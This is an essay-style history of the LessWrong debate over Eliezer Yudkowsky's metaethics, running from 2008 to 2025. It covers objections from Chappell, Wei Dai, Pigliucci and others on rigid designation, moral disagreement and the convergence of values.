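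On Chappell's reading, "right" means something like "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods in the world such as people's lives and happiness. The word refers to those goods, rather than to anyone's desires, but it does so because they are what the speaker, suitably idealized, desires. Murder would therefore still be wrong if Chappell had the desires of a serial killer. But a Chappell with those desires would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" is true, so he and the real Chappell would not be disagreeing when one called murder right and the other called it wrong.

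Yudkowsky thought well of this summary. Chappell liked that the theory needs no mysterious moral facts and doesn't let anyone make an act right by changing what people desire. But he had several objections, the first of which he had raised before. He imagined Bob stubbornly opposed to abortion and Jane stubbornly in favor of it, with neither disposed to change their mind whatever they learned. The theory implies that they don't really disagree. Chappell thought it part of our concept of morality that two people can share the concept and still disagree about the most basic questions.

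He also objected that the theory makes people infallible where they shouldn't be. Under the theory, Bob can misjudge what his deepest values are, but he can know without investigation that those values, once idealized, are right, because the word "right" gets its meaning from them. That is hard to believe, since a man who grew up among torturers can sensibly wonder whether his most basic ideals are wrong, not only whether he has identified them correctly.

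Finally, Chappell thought that the theory was subjectivism one level up, because it holds that desire determines what "right" means, even though it doesn't define "right" as "what I desire". He thought an adequately objective theory would do neither.

One reader replied that a theory as objective as Chappell wanted is impossible, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents such as humans, and many other possible minds don't contain it. The reader added that people know their own values imperfectly, so they can be wrong about them and can seem to disagree fundamentally even if they don't. Yudkowsky had given the same answer in 2008. It accounts for people's ordinary doubts, but it can't account for Bob and Jane, whom Chappell had described as people further information wouldn't sway, or for the man who doubts his ideals after he has identified them.

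An objective morality may be impossible, but saying so is a strange defense of the theory, because an error theorist can agree. If people use "right" to claim an authority that nothing could have, the natural conclusion is that their claims are false. Chappell advised readers who rejected objective moral facts to draw that conclusion and become error theorists. He compared the case to the tooth fairy. If we use that name for the parent who puts a coin under the pillow, "the tooth fairy exists" becomes true, but a child who believes in the tooth fairy believes in something else.

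The strength of the comparison depends on how much of the ordinary idea of morality survives in Yudkowsky's version. People kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after physicists split one, because most of what they had believed about atoms remained true. In Yudkowsky's version, moral claims can be true, people can be wrong about them, and wanting to kill doesn't make killing right. This preserves much more of the original idea than a child can keep of the tooth fairy after learning that she was a parent. But his version drops the idea that all moral speakers are talking about the same thing and that a perfectly reasonable villain is making a mistake. Those who care most about that idea, as Chappell did, will think Yudkowsky has changed the subject.

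Chappell was still discussing rigid designation with LessWrong readers in December 2012. Rigid designation does less for the theory than its supporters hoped. It prevents the truth of a moral sentence from changing when the speaker's desires change, but it doesn't give two speakers with different desires a common subject. Suppose that a French speaker uses "polite" as a rigid name for French table manners as they now are. Those manners would then remain polite in every possible situation, even one in which the French had different manners. Nobody would conclude that etiquette had become objective, or that a Japanese diner who used a corresponding word for Japanese manners was mistaken.

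### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers had already examined a very similar problem. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". When they say "water is XYZ" and we say "water is H2O", nobody is wrong, because their word refers to a different substance from ours. Visitors from Earth might argue with them at first, but would stop once they had analyzed the liquid.

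Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment in "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). They were arguing against realists who thought that "good" refers to whatever natural property actually guides people's use of the word, as "water" refers to H2O. They supposed that on Earth this property has to do with the consequences of actions. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily, and the property that guides their moral words has to do with duties and rules. Both peoples use "good" and "right" to judge one another and to decide what to do. If "right" worked like "water", travelers who discovered all this would conclude that the two peoples had never disagreed, but Horgan and Timmons thought the travelers would see a disagreement about morality.

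The fully informed Bob and Sally are almost exactly like these two peoples, except that each is a single person. Yudkowsky's theory says that Bob and Sally have different functions and are therefore talking about different subjects, which is the verdict Horgan and Timmons thought absurd.

Yudkowsky could reply that the travelers are in conflict, which people easily mistake for disagreement. In August 2008, Mijic had imagined humans and Pebblesorters at war over the galaxy and said that they seemed to be disagreeing about something. Yudkowsky asked him whether humans disagree with natural selection, and how anyone would argue natural selection into agreement. Another commenter gave the example of a fox and a rabbit, whose goals conflict, though it would be odd to say that one of them has made a philosophical error.

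The reply is persuasive about foxes and paperclip maximizers, which don't offer reasons or feel guilty, but less so the more the other party resembles us. The people of Moral Twin Earth blame each other, apologize, and change their minds after an argument. When one of them says "lying is always wrong," it is hard not to think the claim is about the same thing as our own claims about lying. In Yudkowsky's theory, whether two people are talking about the same thing depends on how much their standards have in common, while ordinary judgment seems to depend more on what they do with the word "wrong."

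Horgan and Timmons were attacking realists, so realists can't claim victory just by siding with Chappell. Anyone who says that "right" refers to an objective property has to explain how people with radically different moral beliefs all refer to it. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, examined attempts to settle the matter with a general theory of what determines the content of people's thoughts. Harman and Sharon Street argued from moral disagreement to relativism, using the principle that people should be interpreted so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. This principle supports relativism because the easiest way to make both Bob's and Sally's beliefs true is to suppose that the beliefs are about different things. Robert Williams tried to show that there is real moral disagreement by instead interpreting people as being as rational as possible. Dogramaci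 criticized both approaches in defense of commonsense moral realism.

Yudkowsky also needed such a theory, because his claim that paperclip maximizers and Babyeaters don't disagree with us depends on how words come to refer to what they do. In his 2008 posts, he supported this claim mainly with examples.

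## How later readers judged the exchange

LessWrong readers never quite agreed on what Yudkowsky's theory was, which made it hard to judge. In January 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a contributor who called metaethics his specialty, wrote that he couldn't work out Yudkowsky's position and asked other readers to explain it. He noted that Robin Hanson and Toby Ord had also failed to understand it. He thought part of the trouble was that Yudkowsky had got little out of academic philosophy and used his own vocabulary, which a newcomer might have to read hundreds of posts to learn. Muehlhauser wanted plain answers to the standard questions, such as whether moral statements can be true and how moral judgments motivate people.

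### Explaining the theory to Muehlhauser

The explanations he received conflicted. One reader said that under the theory, each agent should maximize its own preferences, so "should" means one thing for Alice and another for Bob, although people may be similar enough for a common human "should" to make sense. Another said that "morality" refers to one particular set of values, which humans happen to care about and paperclip maximizers don't. On the first account, a paperclip maximizer does what it should whenever it makes a paperclip, while on the second it understands what it should do but ignores it.

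Yudkowsky joined the discussion and said the closest views to his own that he had found in academic philosophy were "moral functionalism" and "analytical descriptivism", both associated with the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson holds that people's moral beliefs form a network that would settle after enough discussion and criticism, and that "right" refers to whatever natural property best fits the word's place in the settled network. Yudkowsky added that moral statements can be true, but that people who say "should" aren't all talking about the same facts, which creates an illusion of disagreement.

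That sounds like a separate "should" for each agent. But Yudkowsky also denied that things become valuable because someone values them, since he thought it made no moral difference whether a paperclip maximizer likes paperclips. The two statements are consistent, because a speaker's values can determine what "right" refers to without being what it refers to. A reader could easily take in one statement and miss the other.

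Muehlhauser listed five things he thought he understood. Yudkowsky accepted four and questioned the fifth, that nothing is fundamentally moral, by asking what it would be like if something were. He thought people had been "confused and looking in the wrong closet", rather than searching the right one and finding it empty. Muehlhauser said Richard Chappell's summary in terms of rigid designation finally made sense of the theory for him. But he also suspected that using moral words this way might be a kind of trick, perhaps unintended, that kept their air of absoluteness when it was no longer justified.

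One participant was frightened by how rarely anyone on the site called Yudkowsky's positions plainly false. Another replied that his claims took "an absolute hammering" there. A third had read all the old posts in order and seen the same critics return in thread after thread. This reader noticed that people who disagreed sharply with Yudkowsky tended to leave after a while, because there was little reward for staying. If that is right, later verdicts on LessWrong come disproportionately from people who found his writing worthwhile enough to keep reading.

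### When reflection gives no single answer

Soon afterwards Muehlhauser argued that metaethics had become urgent, because if an AI was going to decide the fate of the galaxy, someone had to work out what values to give it. He wanted many more people to check Yudkowsky's theory before anyone relied on it. Yudkowsky acknowledged "the partial failure of the metaethics sequence", as readers called the 2008 posts. But he thought Muehlhauser was setting out to resolve confusions that he himself had already resolved and written up, and that "only some people got the writeup".

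Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had contributed to the site's work on decision theory, objected to the theory itself rather than to how Yudkowsky had explained it. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky had said that a person's extrapolated morality defines "right" only insofar as the extrapolation is coherent. Dai pointed out that a typical person's values might not become coherent under reflection, in which case Yudkowsky's "right" would refer to nothing. Dai thought the word should still mean something even then.

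Dai had a practical and a philosophical reason to care whether "right" refers to anything. If it referred to nothing, an AI programmed to do what is right would do nothing. The sentence "it's right for me to save that child" would also mean nothing, although Dai was sure from introspection that he meant something by it.

A reader, TheOtherDave, answered that sincerity proves very little here. A religious man may sincerely say that God has commanded him to save a child, but that is no evidence that God exists. TheOtherDave preferred to drop the word "right" and talk about how to save children. This is the error theorist's reply, and it works against the philosophical reason, because people can mean something by a word, in that they have a definite idea in mind, even if nothing in the world matches that idea.

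Dai admitted to Yudkowsky that he had no satisfactory theory. He was sure only that the correct one had to be at least as good as acting on his current preferences without any extrapolation, and that doing nothing was worse than acting on them. Vladimir Nesov, another regular, didn't think doing nothing was so bad, because an AI that looked for coherence, found none and shut itself down would leave people with their current minds, so they could still act on their current preferences. Nesov's point is a good answer to the practical reason, provided the AI does shut down.

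Nesov also doubted that coherence mattered so much. He argued that if a mind's values grew incoherently by mistake, the mind could correct them, and if it wasn't a mistake, there was nothing to regret. Dai replied that this was Nesov's theory, not Yudkowsky's. He understood Yudkowsky's theory to need fixed definitions of "extrapolation" and "coherence" that the person being extrapolated couldn't revise along the way.

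Dai's objection needs only one person, unlike Chappell's example of Bob and Sally. Suppose a woman would become a strict egalitarian if she read the arguments for equality first, and would oppose nearly all taxation if she read the arguments for liberty first. Then there is no fact about what she would think of taxation after reading all the arguments. But she may want to save the child on the tracks whichever arguments she reads first. Yudkowsky's qualification allows for this, because "right" can refer to whatever she would conclude in every reading order and be undefined elsewhere. "Bald" is still meaningful despite its borderline cases. So Dai's conclusion that "right" names nothing follows only if this incoherence affects nearly all moral questions. A smaller amount would still be awkward, since it would probably affect the questions people most want answered.

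### Morality as logic

MinibearRex's 2012 repost of the June argument drew no replies, perhaps because readers agreed with it or were tired of it. Other posts in the same rerun did get replies. Under *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, a commenter challenged Yudkowsky's comparison between moral reasoning and Löb's theorem. The theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but someone outside the system can still have good reason to trust it. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic has no ethical content, and that people would need a way to show that a moral statement is false before they could tell a good moral system from a bad one. The analogy is fairly limited by this objection, because a mathematician who worries about one system can examine it from a stronger one, but Yudkowsky's theory has no stronger morality to offer a person who worries about their own.

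Yudkowsky restated his view in December 2012 in "By Which It May Be Judged", part of a new series on the theory of knowledge. His main example was again three people who find a pie, this time in a place that nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky argued that, with no other relevant facts, fairness means dividing the pie equally. The number of people is a physical fact and the rule of division is a logical one, and together they yield a third each. With a fourth person, the same rule would have yielded a quarter each.

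He then argued that rightness belongs on the logical side, and that in moral judgment "it's logic all the way down". No physical change to the universe, he said, would make it right to slaughter babies, even the discovery of a stone tablet with new commandments. He wrote that when nobody can imagine a coherent world in which a statement is false, that is a sign of a logical truth. He answered Moore's open question much as he had in 2008, this time with a function that ranks life above paperclips.

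Yudkowsky's theory had hardly changed since 2008, when he approached it through psychology and many readers concluded that he was describing brains. In 2012 he started from the claim that everything people talk about belongs to physics or logic, and asked which of the two morality belonged to. This approach is clearer and makes the theory sound much less like relativism.

The argument from what people can imagine is new, but it is weaker than it looks. If "water" is a rigid designator, water is H2O in every possible situation, even though chemists discovered this by experiment and it isn't a truth of logic. If "right" also has a fixed reference, as Yudkowsky's supporters said, then slaughtering babies stays wrong however we imagine the universe changing, for the same reason. The stone tablet example shows at most that the reference is fixed, not what it is fixed to.

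### A philosopher's reply

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, had little sympathy for LessWrong and thought its ideas about a coming Singularity were close to pseudoscience. But in his January 2013 blog reply, *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Pigliucci (2013) judged that Yudkowsky was largely right. He accepted the analysis of the pie and agreed that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic.

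Pigliucci thought Yudkowsky went wrong with "all the way down". He argued that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics can establish that life is better than paperclips, so Yudkowsky must have assumed it without saying so. Pigliucci thought biology justified the assumption, because humans are conscious social animals with certain needs and, as Aristotle held, morality makes sense for beings of a particular kind. In his view, human nature supplies the axioms, and moral reasoning extends and corrects the instincts we evolved.

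One of Pigliucci's readers, Ian Pollock, suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci supposed. Pollock thought Yudkowsky would surely say that biology explains why humans care about morality and not about paperclips. Pigliucci replied that Yudkowsky couldn't coherently say so, because that would mean admitting that the assumptions of morality come from biology. Another commenter suggested that by "logic" Yudkowsky meant formal rules that specify what morality is, much as axioms specify the natural numbers. Pigliucci answered that morality, unlike numbers, has no essence, since it is "a contingent concept that applies to contingent beings".

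Pollock was right that the two claims are compatible. Something in the Pebblesorters' history explains why they care about prime numbers, but their history doesn't make 13 prime. A disagreement remains over what would be right if human nature were different. If human nature supplies the axioms, then different acts would have been right for people had evolution made them indifferent to their children. Yudkowsky had rejected that conclusion in "No License To Be Human". But Pigliucci was right that logic doesn't determine whether to use the function that favors life or the one that favors paperclips.

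Pigliucci was harder on Wei Dai, whose short post "Morality Isn't Logical" responded to Yudkowsky. Dai argued that every system of logic has some notion of proof and a way of checking proofs, that moral reasoning has neither, and that people constantly answer moral arguments with opposing ones. Pigliucci recommended an introductory logic book. He wrote that logic includes inductive and probable reasoning, where nobody expects a mathematical proof. He added that evolution and the safety of vaccines remain facts even though people deny them.

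The answer is too quick. People who disagree about a vaccine can look at a trial in which half the patients received it, and both sides know roughly what result would count against them. Dai was asking what plays the role of such a trial in ethics. Pigliucci granted that professional moral philosophers disagree, but he attributed this to technical matters at a high level of discussion. Some of their disputes are technical, but they also disagree about whether anything besides an act's consequences can make it wrong. That question isn't technical, and philosophers haven't settled it any more than anyone else has.

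### Why readers said they were confused

By the autumn of 2013, LessWrong users commonly said that the metaethics posts had failed, and the site's wiki said so too. In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, Hallquist (2013) wrote that this puzzled him because the posts had made perfect sense to him. He had studied philosophy, thought of rigid designation on his own, and read Yudkowsky's story about the Babyeaters first. He was considering a series to explain the posts and wanted to know what had gone wrong. The thread received 231 comments, none from Yudkowsky.

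The most popular reply came from a reader called Ishaan, who thought Yudkowsky's claim that morality isn't arbitrary seemed to contradict his claim that no argument for it would persuade every mind. Ishaan explained that Yudkowsky defines "good" roughly as what humanity would want on reflection. Under that definition, a paperclip maximizer can agree that killing is immoral and go on killing, because it doesn't care about morality. Ishaan thought that once people saw the definition, only a confusion about words remained.

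Rob Bensinger asked how this made ethics different from ice cream. His preference for vanilla isn't arbitrary either, since it has physical causes and he can't change it at will. No argument would make every possible mind share it. Bensinger meant this as a friendly illustration, but it shows that the two claims are easy to reconcile, since even a preference for vanilla satisfies both. Readers who wanted morality to be more than a very widespread taste had reason to feel that the explanation left something out.

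Several others understood Yudkowsky's definition of "good" and objected to it. gjm wrote that it would sound to many people "exactly like moral relativism plus terminological games". nshepperd defended it by supposing that humans value only cake. If "good" meant "whatever humans value", cake would be good only as long as humans valued it. nshepperd argued that Yudkowsky's definition instead makes "good" another word for cake, so cake is good whatever humans value. Jack called this an excellent description, but asked why "good" shouldn't just mean whatever humans value, since checking what they value is the only way to find out what the word refers to. He suspected that LessWrong readers had argued with so many relativists that they couldn't bear to share a label with them.

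Even readers who had looked up the labels had trouble with them. Jack insisted that philosophers define moral realism to exclude views on which moral facts depend on minds. But Douglas Knight found that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral realism, counts such views as realist. Some of the dispute over whether Yudkowsky was a realist therefore came from an existing disagreement among philosophers about what the term covers.

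Muehlhauser was still confused nearly three years after his first request, but he could now say why. He thought Yudkowsky had shown that something like moral realism was possible in a purely physical universe, and had then written as though it were true. It would be true only if people's values converged as they learned more and removed contradictions, and he couldn't find the argument that they would. Hallquist pointed him to a post on the psychological unity of humankind. Muehlhauser called it "more like a hand-wave" and cited nine works that were pessimistic about convergence. The only optimistic work he knew was by the philosopher Michael Smith.

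Ishaan objected that some of the nine items on the list show only that rational agents needn't converge, which is no surprise to anyone who accepts that paperclip maximizers are possible. Ishaan added that whether humans would converge is a question about humans, and philosophy may not be the way to answer it. Another participant raised the case of psychopaths, who make up about one percent of the population. Yudkowsky had set them aside by speaking of "neurologically intact" people, but there is some evidence that psychopathy is a stable evolutionary strategy rather than a breakdown. If so, "intact" has to mean something like "having the usual moral feelings", and the claim that intact people share moral feelings is close to true by definition.

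Other readers had never accepted Yudkowsky's premises. Tim Tyler remembered the posts as long, rambling special pleading from premises he didn't share. Byrnema could identify where she disagreed. Yudkowsky had asked readers whether they would kill babies if that were inherently the right thing to do, expecting them to recoil. She easily thought of cases: the babies might be certain to suffer, or they might be baby mosquitoes carrying malaria. TheOtherDave thought it only fair to assume human babies, but agreed that in some scenarios killing even those would be better than not. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that such cases change the facts and not the moral standard, but his question was supposed to make readers feel that the standard is fixed, and it didn't have that effect on Byrnema.

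Hallquist agreed that the posts were long and rambling, but pointed out that Yudkowsky's series on quantum mechanics was too. Length alone doesn't explain why people found these posts so much harder. The vocabulary was probably a bigger obstacle. Larks, who had studied philosophy, said the theory became much clearer once he saw that it was about rigid designation, and that it hadn't helped when Yudkowsky started using the term incorrectly. Pigliucci had made a similar complaint in a footnote. Komponisto thought the whole series should have been about the orthogonality thesis instead of how words refer.

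Some readers had no difficulty with the posts. TsviBT had never heard of rigid designators, and the posts made perfect sense to him. Carinthium had been a moral nihilist until he read Yudkowsky's essays, which persuaded him that ethics could exist despite the gap between "is" and "ought". Another reader took two years to accept the theory.

Someone in the thread ran a poll on whether people had understood the posts when they read them. The answers surprised Hallquist, who began to wonder whether the complaints had come from a loud minority. A skeptic replied that people who misunderstand something often don't know it, and another asked how anyone could tell, since there was no set of problems to test them on. This is the poll's main weakness, and it affects the rest of the thread too. The respondents had also been interested enough to open a post about misunderstanding, so their answers don't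 show how well readers in general understood the posts. The thread can still establish that a particular confusion existed, and it also shows that people who said they understood the theory described it in different ways. Some thought "good" referred to what humanity would want, others to what each speaker would want, and one suspected Yudkowsky of having left it vague on purpose.

About eight years later, the commenter TAG added that Yudkowsky seemed to have argued from a novel definition, though he was known for disliking arguments by definition. Ishaan's explanation is open to this objection. If the puzzle disappears once readers learn what Yudkowsky means by "good", they can still ask why they should use the word his way.

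### Recent verdicts

Yudkowsky later gave up the plan the theory was meant to serve, at least for the first powerful AI. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he wrote that building a machine to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition was unworkable on a first try, because human values are too complicated to get right without room for error. This objection is about engineering and doesn't affect his account of "right".

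In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used one of Yudkowsky's warnings to challenge the hope that human values would converge. Yudkowsky had long held that human values are fragile, meaning that a machine with nearly the right values might still produce a worthless future. Carlsmith asked why the same shouldn't be true between one human and another. If a small difference in values becomes enormous when a powerful mind pursues it to the limit, then a future built on a neighbor's values after unlimited reflection might look almost as bad as a universe full of paperclips. The argument doesn't prove that people's values diverge, but it makes it harder to be very pessimistic about machines and relaxed about the differences among humans.

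Later readers have accepted the June argument more readily. LessWrong posts still link to it as settled, including "A philosophical kernel: biting analytic bullets" in August 2025. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brings back the Pebblesorters as birdlike aliens who insist on a prime number of stones in their nests. As in 2008, the aliens mistakenly expect other intelligent creatures to care about the same thing.

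Wei Dai made the sharpest recent criticism of Yudkowsky's metaethics in late 2025. Programmers have a rule against inventing their own encryption, because a code that its author can't break may be easy for someone else to break. Dai urged AI researchers to treat metaethics the same way, and one of his examples was Yudkowsky, who he thought had been too confident in his metaethics. Dai also thought it was a bad plan to try to solve such problems against a deadline, in order to build the answer into an AI, while most professional philosophers thought the answer was wrong.

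Dai had explained his own uncertainty in "Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives" (2014). At one end of his list, there are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilizations discover them and come to share the same goals. At the other end, there are no facts about what anyone should do, or even about what is rational. In between, each person's reflection might settle on stable values of their own, or it might lead the same person to different values depending on how they reflect. Yudkowsky's theory works best if reflection settles on stable values, and Dai saw no argument that ruled out the other cases.

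A defender replied that Yudkowsky hadn't got everything right in 2008, but that he knew of no better or more accessible place to start. The defender thought it was worth building on the basic ideas instead of going over them forever. Another participant questioned the appeal to professional opinion. He said that someone might reason correctly and not yet have convinced the field, or might discount professional opinion because they think academic philosophy rewards the wrong things. But he immediately acknowledged that a person can have good grounds for thinking that nearly everyone else is wrong about a question without having good grounds for thinking that their own answer is right.
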